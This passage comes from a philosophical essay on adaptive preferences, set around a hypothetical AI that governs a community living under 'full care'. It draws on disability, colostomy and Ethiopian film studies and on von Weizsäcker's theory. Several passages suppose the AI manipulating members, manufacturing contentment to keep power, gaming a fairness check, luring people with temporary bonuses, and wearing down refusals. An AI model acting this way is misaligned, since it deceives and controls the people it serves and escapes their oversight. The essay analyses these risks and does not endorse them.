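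The philosopher Alison Jaggar has criticised Nussbaum's method for who controls it. Nussbaum consults others, but she and people who reason as she does decide which answers show considered judgement. The poor women the list is meant to help have no assured way to overrule them. Nussbaum treats the list as open to revision, which partly answers the complaint, but she still decides which revisions to accept. The AI would have the same authority and far more power. If the members wrote their own list, the AI could attribute anything missing from it to their long adaptation.

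Begon answers Barnes by separating two claims people make when they call a preference adaptive. One is that the preference is irrational and a poor guide to the person's own interests. The other is only that it is a poor guide to what others owe her. A widow may be entirely reasonable to put her children's food before her own, but she is no less entitled to medical care. Similarly, the AI could accept that full care suits a member and still think it owes her a vote. This avoids insulting her, but the AI would have to rely on a view about what people are owed, which the members may also dispute.

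Barnes's argument shows that a helper needs some evidence of harm other than the helper's own ranking of lives, but it does not show that contented people are always right about their lives.

### What disabled people report

Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published the best-known study of this in 1999, based on semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox, because most outsiders expect such lives to go badly. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, those who answered positively often mentioned the abilities they still had, new ways of coping, and being an inspiration to others. Those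 who answered negatively often mentioned pain and fatigue.

The figure also means that almost half did not rate their lives as good. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* reports lower average happiness among disabled people than among others, and some people's well-being declines for years after they become disabled. The paradox is therefore a reason not to assume that a disabled person is unhappy, but it does not justify assuming that she is happy.

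It is also unclear what people mean when they rate their quality of life. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the nerve disease ALS, disputes the idea that they answer by adding up the good and bad things in their lives. Participants described the good things they still experienced and treated their disability as a fact of life. If people answer this way, a high rating does not mean that they find their disability unimportant.

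People with disabilities might also be hiding unhappiness or using the rating scale differently. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes several tests of this. In one, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic, and the others only that it came from a university. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with their lives. In another, patients on kidney dialysis carried devices that asked about their mood at random times for a week, and their moods differed only slightly from those of healthy people. In a third, people with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to an unpleasant boss, much as healthy people did, so they were probably not using the scale more generously. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that most of this contentment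 is real.

Helpers may still look for reasons to doubt people who say they are content. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that the adults rated their lives more highly than caregivers and others who answered for them did. The reviewers suggested that the adults might be content because they had experienced little else. That could be true, but Barnes distrusts this kind of explanation because nobody would have asked for one if the ratings had been low. The reviewers also suggested that caregivers might be comparing these lives with their own, in which case the caregivers would be the ones who were mistaken.

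### What a colostomy is worth

A colostomy is an opening that surgeons make in the abdomen so that waste passes into a bag. Some patients have it for life, while others have it reversed and so know life both with and without it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public online.

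They used the time trade-off method, in which a person imagines living for a fixed period with the condition and says how much of that time she would give up to live the rest without it. If she would give up two years out of ten, she values life with the condition at 0.8, where full health is 1. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) lists the values, and the last column here converts them into months.

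| Group | People | Value of life with a colostomy | Months they would give up out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 95 | 0.84 | 19 |
| Former patients | 100 | 0.64 | 43 |
| Members of the public | 567 | 0.63 | 44 |

Former patients gave almost the same answer as people who had never had a colostomy. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients were relying on a theory about how colostomies affect people's lives rather than on accurate memories. But the survey did not follow the same patients before and after the reversal, so current and former patients may always have differed.

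The former patients may also be remembering correctly. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reported on 71 people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation. It was permanent for 30, and the other 41 could expect a reversal. Over six months, the permanent group's rating of how good their lives were rose from 5.6 to 6.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The reversible group's rating slipped from 5.8 to 5.3, a change small enough to be chance. Symptoms bothered both groups equally. Only 33 patients gave usable ratings at both the start and the end. But whether a reversal is possible depends mostly on anatomy rather than temperament, so knowing that nothing would change probably helped the permanent group adjust. If former patients never adjusted because they were waiting for a reversal, their low valuation could accurately reflect a harder time.

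Neither the helper nor the person who says they are content is clearly the authority. Outsiders who imagine a disability tend to think only about what it would change and forget the many parts of life that would stay the same, an error called the focusing illusion. In one comparison that *Decision-making strategies* cites, healthy people valued life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients at 0.56. Even people who treat a condition can misjudge it. When 156 health professionals ranked the problems that colostomy patients face, about half matched the patients' own rankings poorly, according to *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy‐related problems*.

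Patients know their daily lives better than anyone else, but they do not always know what would happen if their lives changed. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people with spinal cord injuries predicted that their health ratings would rise by 0.16 over the study, but the ratings rose by only 0.06. Disagreement between patients and the public also varies with severity. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients valued severe bowel disease at 0.73 and the public valued it at 0.65, but they agreed about the mild form.

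Health services still have to choose whose answers to use. Kahneman (2008) said in a lecture that Britain, like most places, consults the public, although patients give substantially different answers. The AI would have even less evidence. Some members of the community have gone from self-rule to full care and others have known only full care, but none has gone back to self-rule, so none is in the position of the former patients.

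### What more knowledge would settle

An AI might know far more about the members than doctors know about their patients, and some of these disagreements come from mistakes that information can correct. Loewenstein and Ubel tried to correct one such mistake by asking people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they had expected. Afterwards, the participants predicted a better quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg.

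The researchers then tested whether this changed what people would give up to avoid a disability. Participants said how many years of life they would sacrifice, or what risk of death they would accept, to be free of paraplegia, a colostomy, a below-the-knee amputation or chronic pain. The exercise made no significant difference for any of the four conditions. Participants expected to be happier with a disability than they had predicted before the exercise, but they were about as unwilling to have one.

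In one of Loewenstein and Ubel's studies, the typical colostomy patient had a near-normal mood but would have given up 18 of her last 120 months of life to be rid of the colostomy. The researchers infer that people care about things that mood does not measure, such as what they are able to do and what their lives mean. When a short exercise fails to change someone's answer, that is only modest evidence, since longer experience might have changed it. But it suggests that some disagreement about disability comes from different values rather than factual error.

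The same could happen in the community. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that a member will live to 90 under full care and 85 under self-rule, and will be equally cheerful either way. It recommends full care. She accepts both predictions but says she would give up eight years to have a say. The AI has no more facts to offer her, because they disagree about how much having a say is worth.

Knowledge would therefore help more with some of the mistakes Khader describes than with others. An AI that knew what choices a member had would rarely mistake a forced choice for a deep preference. If it knew what she was protecting, it could see that she was trading one good for another, though it might still weigh the two differently. It would have the most trouble telling difference from deprivation, because it could know everything about how people live and still not know which ways of living are worse.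 It can be hard to tell whether relevant facts are still missing, though. The member who would give up eight years for a say may be imagining an assembly that listens to her, and might change her mind after a year of meetings.

### The harm of changing someone's values

Even if the AI were right that a want was diminished, trying to change it could do harm. Engel (2020), in *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing "preference" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". Each calls for a different response from a helper. The AI can correct a member's false belief with evidence, and it can offer her better options if she is choosing the least bad one. A desire for an easy life may fade when something more interesting comes along.

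Her values are more difficult. Engel argues that people's values are central to their sense of who they are and what their lives mean, so trying to change those values is likely to cause inner conflict and distress, and can make people less able to act for themselves. Some communities also have sacred values, which they treat as infinitely important, and they see even discussing what they would accept in exchange as a violation. If the young members had grown up believing that nobody should rule over another person, a survey asking how many years of life they would trade for a seat on the council might offend them deeply. Khader's remedy of deliberating together might offend them too.

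Engel wants helpers to weigh this harm when they decide whether and how to intervene, but does not rule intervention out. A value that leads a woman to starve herself may be worth disturbing. The members' values do not put their lives at risk, so the case for disturbing those values is weaker. But distress is an unreliable warning here, because decades of comfortable care could change what the members value without causing inner conflict. An AI that watched only for distress would miss the change.

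### Care that other aims have bent

A helper's other preferences may also lead it to misjudge people. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI has picked up a slight preference for preserving humans. They expect its other preferences to distort this one, so that it would preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself.

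Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy to human concern for nature. Even conservationists might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause agony, if they could. People who want to preserve nature usually also want less suffering, and acting on both aims would alter nature. Yudkowsky and Soares also list other ways care could go wrong. An AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or let them change but steer the changes towards its own odd preferences. They offer these as examples, not predictions, because they doubt that an AI would care about people at all.

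Suppose the AI in the community also likes order. It notices that members who argue about the water supply sleep badly and say unkind things, and concludes that their anger is left over from harder times. It soothes them with medicine or conversation, and the quarrels stop. The AI could describe this as freeing people from a diminished way of life, and it might even be sincere, since its liking for order would affect which parts of people's lives it saw as damage.

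Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy and give no evidence about how an actual AI's aims would interact. The analogy is imperfect because people, unlike parasites, can object. Christiano's right to refuse would protect the members only if they objected before the treatment, since people the AI has already soothed may be glad of the treatment. An AI with the right concern for people would have to value their ability to object, even when their objections disturbed the order it liked.

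### Contentment that suits the helper

The AI could also make the opposite mistake and believe reports of contentment that it should doubt. A health service that relied on the widows' answers after the Bengal famine would have treated the widowers first. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that a policy based only on happiness might spend little on preventing spinal injuries, because most injured people regain their good spirits.

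*Happily Hopeless* suggests how an AI could produce this kind of contentment with little effort. Patients with permanent colostomies were worse off in one clear respect than those with temporary ones, but after six months they rated their lives 1.6 points higher. An AI that announced that self-rule would never return might see the members' satisfaction rise in the same way. It would keep its power without having to teach them to govern, and it could point to good survey results.

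The AI could even borrow Barnes's argument and ask what right anyone has to say that people without power live diminished lives. The members might ask the same thing, and they might be right. But disabled people have used their testimony against doctors, officials and philosophers who had more authority than they did. In the community, the members' contentment supports the AI, which has all the authority and also decides what they can compare their lives with. Their testimony may still be true, but the AI is the wrong judge of it.

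Unless the evidence improves, a helper who tries harder to avoid doubting people with good lives will more often believe people who have learnt to settle for less, and vice versa. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people who say they are content have good lives by any standard they would accept on reflection, and the other 300 have learnt to settle for less. A suspicious AI that doubts 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second wrongly doubts 140 people and wrongly believes 60. A trusting AI that doubts 2 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second wrongly doubts 14 and wrongly believes 240.

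| | Suspicious AI | Trusting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members with good lives whom it wrongly doubts | 140 | 14 |
| Members who have settled for less whom it wrongly believes | 60 | 240 |

The trusting AI wrongs 126 fewer of the first group and fails 180 more of the second. It does better only if wrongly doubting someone is more than about 1.4 times as bad as wrongly believing someone (180 ÷ 126). How bad each mistake is depends on its consequences. Doubting a member might lead to a polite question or to years of unwanted re-education, and believing her might mean she loses a hobby or any say in her future. An AI that wants to keep control has a motive to overestimate the harm of doubting people, and one that wants to remake them has a motive to underestimate it.

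One check is to compare how the AI treats contentment that suits its interests with contentment that conflicts with them. For example, some members may be content to farm a valley that it wants for its power stations. If it accepts that people are happy without a vote, but decides that the farmers are clinging to a diminished way of life, its own interests are probably influencing its judgement. The members could make this comparison themselves if the AI published its decisions and reasons. An AI that knew about the check could pass it by giving up a few valleys it hardly needed, so a good record would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

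## Correcting for adaptation by widening people's options

The AI could make more arrangements available to the members, tell them truthfully what each involves, and follow what they then choose, instead of trying to judge whether their contentment is genuine. Baber gives much the same advice about poor women. She says they need information and better options rather than someone else's idea of flourishing. If her advice also applies here, the AI can correct for adaptation without a standard of a good life.

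However, new options change the people who take them. A member who tries the council may come to like it because she has got used to it, just as she got used to full care. The AI then has to decide how much weight to give her choices before and after the change.

### A measuring rod that changes length

Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's wants. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), Carl Christian von Weizsäcker points out that if the economy also shapes those wants, this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. The rod could still be useful if we knew how its length changed, so he proposes a rule for how wants change.

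He supposes that a person who lives with the same things for long enough settles into a particular set of wants. Her wants are adaptive, in his sense, if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x*, she still prefers *y* once she is used to *y*. If such a person lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after settling there.

Elster's adaptive preferences form because something is out of reach, but von Weizsäcker's definition does not mention this. He describes a general resistance to change, in which people value what they have more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they had something else. A person whose wants never change also fits his definition.

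We can compare the older member's earlier scores with those she would give after a long time under the council. She and her neighbours governed themselves before the AI took control, so her scores from then show what she wanted under self-rule.

| What she is used to | Self-rule | Council | Full care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rule | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Council | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Full care | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The only move she ever wants is from the council to self-rule, because she scores self-rule 8 and the council 7. Once she is used to self-rule, she scores it 9 and the council 7, so she still favours the move. Her preferences are therefore adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense.

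### Why wanted improvements do not run in a circle

Following people's wants step by step would be pointless if the steps could lead back to the start. Suppose a member living under full care wanted to move to the council, then to self-rule, and then back to full care. An AI that followed her wants would keep moving her in a circle, and nobody could say that any of the three arrangements was better than the others.

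Von Weizsäcker's main result is that adaptive wants rule out such circles under three conditions. First, small changes in what people have or want must not suddenly reverse their ranking. Second, more of every good must always be better. The third is a technical condition on how a person's trade-offs between two goods may shift as her wants change.

The conditions matter, as his own counterexample shows. Imagine a person with only three options, A, B and C, who ranks them as follows, best to worst:

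- used to A: B, A, C
- used to B: C, B, A
- used to C: A, C, B

She moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A, and after each move she still prefers the new arrangement to the one she left. Her wants are adaptive, yet she ends up back where she started. The general result also does not cover the community's three arrangements, because they are separate options rather than quantities that vary smoothly.

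A shorter proof does cover them, if the scores she gives at different times are comparable. It assumes that she scores each arrangement at least as high when she is used to it as at any other time. The table meets this assumption: 9 is the highest score in the self-rule column, 7 in the council column (where she gives it twice) and 6 in the full-care column. Write *u*(*x* | *y*) for the score she gives *x* when she is used to *y*, and suppose she takes two wanted steps, from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*. Then

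*u*(*a* | *a*) < *u*(*b* | *a*) ≤ *u*(*b* | *b*) < *u*(*c* | *b*) ≤ *u*(*c* | *c*)

Each "<" holds because she wanted the step, and each "≤" holds because she scores an arrangement highest once she is used to it. So the score she gives her current life rises with every step. She can never return to *a*, because its score would have to be higher than itself. For her one wanted move, the chain is 7 < 8 ≤ 9.

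The weak point is comparing her scores across time, because if she has grown easier to please, as in Sen's example, a rising score might reflect only her mood. Von Weizsäcker's longer proof avoids this problem by using only the order in which she ranks things.

He also proves a converse. If a series of wanted improvements never leads back to where it started, and what a person ends up choosing on a given budget does not depend on what she wanted at the start, then there is a fixed index of everything she could have. The index ranks *y* above *x* exactly when some series of wanted improvements leads from *x* to *y*. An AI could use such an index to judge whether one arrangement is better for her than another, and the ranking would come entirely from her own wants.

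### Stuck under full care

The index does not help the older member as she is now. She is used to full care and scores it 6, the council 5 and self-rule 4, so she asks to stay under full care. If the AI had put her under the council all those years ago, she would now be asking for self-rule. A method that takes only the steps people want therefore leaves people like her in the arrangement the AI chose for them.

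Von Weizsäcker recognises that people can get stuck in this way. He gives the example of health care in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, which pay for it quite differently. Each public strongly prefers its own system, and none of the three governments could switch to another's. He guesses that one system is better than the others by his index, and that the other two countries could improve but will not. A person can sometimes escape by taking small steps, or by borrowing to live above her budget until her wants catch up with the change.

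A *reversible trial*, meaning a period under a new arrangement with a secure right to go back, can provide the missing step. Suppose the older member scores the council 5 because she is unsure about it. She thinks it equally likely that it would turn out to be worth 7 or 3 to her. A permanent move is worth the average, 5, which is less than the 6 she gives full care. But if she can return, she keeps the 7 when the council goes well and goes back to 6 when it goes badly. The average is 6.5, so she accepts. (This treats the trial itself as short enough to ignore.)

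Her acceptance depends on whether she trusts the right to return. If *p* is the probability she gives to the AI honouring it, the trial is worth

5 + 1.5*p*

to her, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above two thirds. A member who thinks the AI is as likely as not to keep its word will refuse, even though she is curious about the council.

Suppose she accepts, and comes to want what she would want after living under the council for a long time. She now scores full care 4, the council 7 and self-rule 8, so she does not want to go back to full care, and she asks for self-rule. She has moved from full care to self-rule in two steps, each of which she wanted, and the AI never had to claim that governing oneself is part of a good life.

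But the same technique could move people to any arrangement. Instead of a trial, the AI could offer a council with an extra month of holidays, enough to bring its score to 6.5, and withdraw the holidays once members had got used to the council. They would still prefer the council to full care, by 7 to 4, and they would have wanted every step. An AI that preferred full care could use a similar bonus in the other direction. The community described earlier gave up its powers in twenty small votes, approving each step from self-rule to full care.

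If the AI could lead the same people in both directions by steps they wanted, they would be going in a circle. At least one of von Weizsäcker's conditions would then be false for them, and there would be no index to appeal to. Where a path runs in only one direction, this may be because nobody has offered the steps for the other. For the older member, self-rule ranks above full care if the trial is offered, but the two have no ranking without it. So an index built only from her wants still depends on who supplies the steps and which steps they think of.

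### Films about people who got ahead

People may turn down even a generous offer if they cannot picture someone like themselves taking it. In *The Future in Mind*, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a story could change this in Doba, a remote and very poor district of Ethiopia. Some villages there could be reached only with camels, and no household in the sample owned a television.

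The team sampled 1,152 households in 64 villages in 2010 and randomly divided those in each village into three groups. Couples in one group walked to a nearby school or training centre to watch four 15-minute documentaries in their own language. Each told the true story of a formerly poor person from a similar district who had done better. One woman built up a flour-trading business, and one man planned and saved for three years to buy a water pump. Couples in a second group watched an Ethiopian comedy, so the team could check whether the outing alone made a difference. The third group only answered the surveys. Nobody received money, equipment or training.

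Five years later the researchers found 96 percent of the households again.

| Outcome after five years | Households that were only surveyed | Difference for those who saw the documentaries | Difference compared with those who saw the comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes worked per adult per day | 326 | +28 | +19 |
| Months short of food in the past year | 2.7 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Children aged 16 to 20 who had finished primary school, per household | 0.07 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
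| School spending, in dollars adjusted for local prices | 19 | +7 | +6 |
| Rating of one's own life, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | +0.22 | +0.12 (may be chance) |

Households in the film group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the surveyed-only group on an overall measure of investment in farming, and 0.25 higher on one of investment in education. If such scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.25 moves the average household from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. That change is modest, but large for an hour of film. Spending on food did not rise. The households seem to have put what they gained into their children, houses, tools and furniture.

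The researchers also asked people what income, wealth and schooling for their eldest child they wanted to achieve, and what they expected in ten years. Aspirations and expectations had both risen, and the index of aspirations was 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations higher than in the other groups. But the films did not lastingly change viewers' patience or attitudes to risk, and left them no better informed about farming methods and no more optimistic about the returns from fertiliser. Viewers' belief that they controlled their own lives grew stronger in the first six months and then faded.

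The result supports part of Baber's case. The people in the documentaries did things that the viewers could already do, such as opening a shop, and many viewers began investing more once they had seen it done, so they had not preferred poverty. But the study does not fit well with the idea that people lack only information, because it found hardly any facts that the viewers had learnt. Seeing somebody succeed seems to have mattered more than being told how to do it.

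The Doba result also eases the worry that raising people's hopes will make them less satisfied with their lives. In Nussbaum's account of the village in Andhra Pradesh, discontent rose sharply after the government's programme. In Doba, viewers' ratings of their lives did not fall and may have risen slightly. The most likely reason is that the viewers could act on what they had seen. The result would probably be different if an AI showed the people it governed a stirring film about self-government but did not allow them any.

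Bernard and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their findings. They chose Doba because it was remote, so that one screening would be memorable, and people with phones would probably forget it sooner. The effect on aspirations, compared with the surveyed-only group, also loses statistical significance under one of their alternative methods of analysis. And the films concerned income, which nearly everyone in Doba wanted more of, while a say in how an AI governs may not be as widely wanted.

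The documentaries were not neutral either. The film-makers wanted viewers to be more ambitious, so they chose four people who had worked hard, planned ahead and succeeded, and left out anyone who had done the same and failed. A fair film about self-rule would also have to show failures, such as a village that mismanaged its harvest.

### Cable television in Indian villages

In a study published in 2009, which Bernard and colleagues list among earlier work on role models, the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster interviewed women in rural India repeatedly over three years, while cable television reached some of their villages and not others. Nobody had picked the programs to teach these women anything in particular. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say over their own lives and had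 fewer children. Some of these changes were as large as the difference the researchers found between women whose schooling differed by about five years.

This is weaker evidence than the Ethiopian trial because cable companies, not a lottery, decided which villages got television. A village that was already changing may have attracted cable sooner. Jensen and Oster argued that attitudes in the villages that got cable had not been changing differently from those in other villages beforehand, but three years of interviews allow only a limited check.

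Baber doubts similar surveys because the women may have described the local code rather than their own opinion, and the same doubt applies to the answers about beating. Television could have taught these women what city people consider a respectable answer. The fall in births is harder to explain in that way. The broadcasters also had their own aims, since they were selling advertising and showed the lives that drew an audience.

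Both studies support trials by volunteers in the community, which has no members who govern and could be shown in a film. If 200 people ran a council for three years on part of the land, their neighbours could watch them argue, make mistakes and perhaps correct them. The trial would not need majority support. Von Weizsäcker thinks that a society which decides everything by majority vote will stagnate, because most people favour whatever they are used to. He expects progress to come from a few people who start something the majority would have rejected, and who turn out to be right about what others will come to want.

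### When people approve afterwards

If 160 of the 200 volunteers want to keep the council after their three years, that doesn't prove that the council suits them better. Under von Weizsäcker's definition, anyone who wanted a change will still favour it once she is used to it, so her approval was certain from the start. People may also come to favour a change they did not want. Von Weizsäcker describes entrepreneurs who rely on this when they launch a product that most customers say they don't want, with Steve Jobs of Apple as his prime example. An AI could therefore expect approval in the end whether it imposed a council or full care.

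Von Weizsäcker considers it good news when, once it has happened, people still approve of a change they wanted, because it means that decisions made in advance will hold up. That is a reasonable standard for judging a new bridge, but it is less useful for judging whether people's wants are a good guide at all.

The AI could learn more by asking again later. Suppose the volunteers agree in advance that, when the trial ends, everyone will go back to full care for a year and then make a final choice. At the end of that year, 110 still want the council. Some of the 50 who changed their minds probably liked the council because they were living under it. Others may have got used to the ease of full care again. It is hard to know exactly how many people the council suits, but the 110 are the best evidence, because they chose it even though they were used to full care.

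The AI would be taking the council away from people who liked it, so they would have to consent beforehand, and 200 volunteers are unlikely to be typical of 3,000 members. But the community would then have some people who had gone back and forth between two arrangements. Smith's former colostomy patients had done something similar, although they may have misremembered it, so it would help if the volunteers kept diaries.

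How long a trial should last is also a matter of judgement. Governing takes time to learn, so a trial of a few months would test people when they were least skilled at it. After ten years, their wants might have changed so much that the right to return meant little to them. A trial between these lengths would let them get to know the council well while they still clearly remembered what they had left.

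### People who refuse every trial

Some members will say no each time, a few because they don't trust the right to return, and others because they expect the trial to change what they care about, even though they trust that right. A woman who loves her quiet life may know that three years of meetings would make her care about drainage and elections, and may not want to become that person.

Von Weizsäcker's theory assumes this problem away by taking as an axiom that people prefer a series of improvements to staying put, even though they know their wants will change along the way. He thinks this is a mild assumption, and for ordinary consumption it probably is, since few people turn down a better flat because they fear getting used to it. But his theory compares different sets of wants only through this axiom, and the woman who refuses rejects the comparison. She judges her later self by the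 wants she has now, as present Bob does when he asks the AI never to show him conspiracy theories.

More information cannot settle whether the AI should respect her refusal, because she has already predicted the trial's effect correctly. The AI can act without settling this, since volunteers can try the council while she keeps full care. By refusing, she then loses only what she would have gained herself, and she doesn't prevent anyone else from taking part.

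The AI could still wear her down by asking repeatedly. Suppose that each time it asks, there is a 5 percent chance that she says yes on a whim. If it asks once a week for a year, she has about a 93 percent chance of accepting at least once. She should therefore decide how often it may ask. Choosing "never" might be a mistake, but if the AI kept asking anyway, it would be choosing the answer for her.

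### Children born into full care

The method assumes that people already have wants. Von Weizsäcker describes a person's starting wants as inherited from her past and shows that they can determine where she ends up. Two people with the same budget may settle into different ways of living, each content, because their starting wants fell on opposite sides of a dividing line. A child under full care has no such past, so whoever brings her up decides which side she starts on.

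He suggests a test for when someone has steered a person wrongly. An advertisement is suspect if it keeps someone in a worse situation that she would otherwise have left. Cigarette advertising may fail this test if a smoker would otherwise have settled into a life without cigarettes that ranks higher by her own index. The AI could apply the test to an adult member by asking whether she would still settle for full care if its lessons and films stopped praising it. The test has no baseline for a child, because every upbringing teaches something and one without any teaching would be neglect.

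The AI could let children spend some of their school years in the volunteers' settlement and some under full care, then offer them both when they grow up. If people from each background mostly chose the same one after living in both, that would be some evidence that it suits them better. But this upbringing would not be neutral either. A child who moves between two ways of living learns that people can choose how they live, while her grandmother may have hoped she would learn to be grateful for the life she has.

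Parents' choices would strongly affect their children. In Doba, adults watched the films, and their children stayed at school longer. The gain was clear among those who had been 11 to 15 at the time. Enrolment did not rise significantly among those who had been 2 to 10, perhaps because officials were already enrolling younger children. If the parents in the community refuse every trial, their children lose opportunities that a later offer may not replace. The AI then has to choose between the parents' wishes and the children's options, and it cannot settle that choice by following what people want.

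### Options that the AI permits

Everything so far takes place inside limits that the AI sets. It can add a council to the list, fund a trial and promise members the right to return if the council turns out badly. It can also end the trial, and nothing prevents it from doing so even when the council is working well.

The AI could make some commitments hard to take back. For example, it might give the volunteers their own seed, tools, power supply and several years of medicine, so that a council could carry on for a while without its permission. This would make the trial easy for the members to reverse but awkward for the AI to reverse. A far more capable AI could still take everything back, so the transfer would show good faith without guaranteeing it.

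Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, argues that institutions can be stable and legitimate only if people's wants are adaptive, and he takes reasonable stability as a sign of legitimacy. This has some merit for institutions that people could replace. A tax system that survives forty years of elections probably has some real acceptance. But full care might last just as long because nobody can end it. If members also come to like it, its stability is evidence about the AI's power and how people adapt, but only weak evidence about whether they would have agreed to it.

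His wider argument was also meant for a world in which many people try many things. He wanted an economics that could do without the usual reference point of an all-knowing, benevolent dictator. In the community, only one party can try things. Even if that party is kind, the members will get only the experiments it thinks of and is willing to allow.

### How thin a standard can be

The AI cannot offer everything, so it has to choose which options to add. It could give the members a thousand new films without giving them any more control over their lives. Von Weizsäcker says that greater freedom is, intuitively, greater choice, but counting choices would favour the films. He adds that people's rights must be compatible with one another, and somebody has to judge whether they are. For example, one member's wish for an assembly to run the harvest conflicts with another's wish to leave it to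 the AI.

The least demanding rule that would correct for adaptation seems to be to favour options that let people change their other options. The members would be able to learn what arrangements are possible, try one, go back, and raise the question again later. Nobody would lose food or medicine by accepting or refusing, since a person who will go hungry if she says no cannot really refuse. This rule is still a standard, but it covers only a few of the ten capabilities on Nussbaum's list, leaving out play and the natural world, among others. It does not rank self-rule above full care, so a member who has tried both could choose to be looked after for the rest of her life.

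A rule about options is too thin for some cases. One example is the woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. A helper could arrange for her to eat as much as they do for a year, with a secure right to go back to the old way. If she then goes back, there is no objection under a rule about options, but there still is under Nussbaum's list. The thinner the standard, the more often it will allow a serious harm to continue because the person harmed has chosen it twice. Full care keeps people in the community fed and healthy, so relying only on a rule about options does less harm there.

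An AI that follows this standard also cannot stay neutral on the question that matters most to the members, which is whether they should have a say in who governs them. Suppose that, after trying both arrangements, most of them vote for full care and ask the AI to make it permanent, so that their grandchildren can never be tempted by politics. The AI has to refuse, because the standard requires it to keep the choice open. But if the members really can bring back the council whenever they wish, they have a say in who governs them, and so they are no longer living under full care as the AI first described it. The AI can still let them decide whether to use that power.
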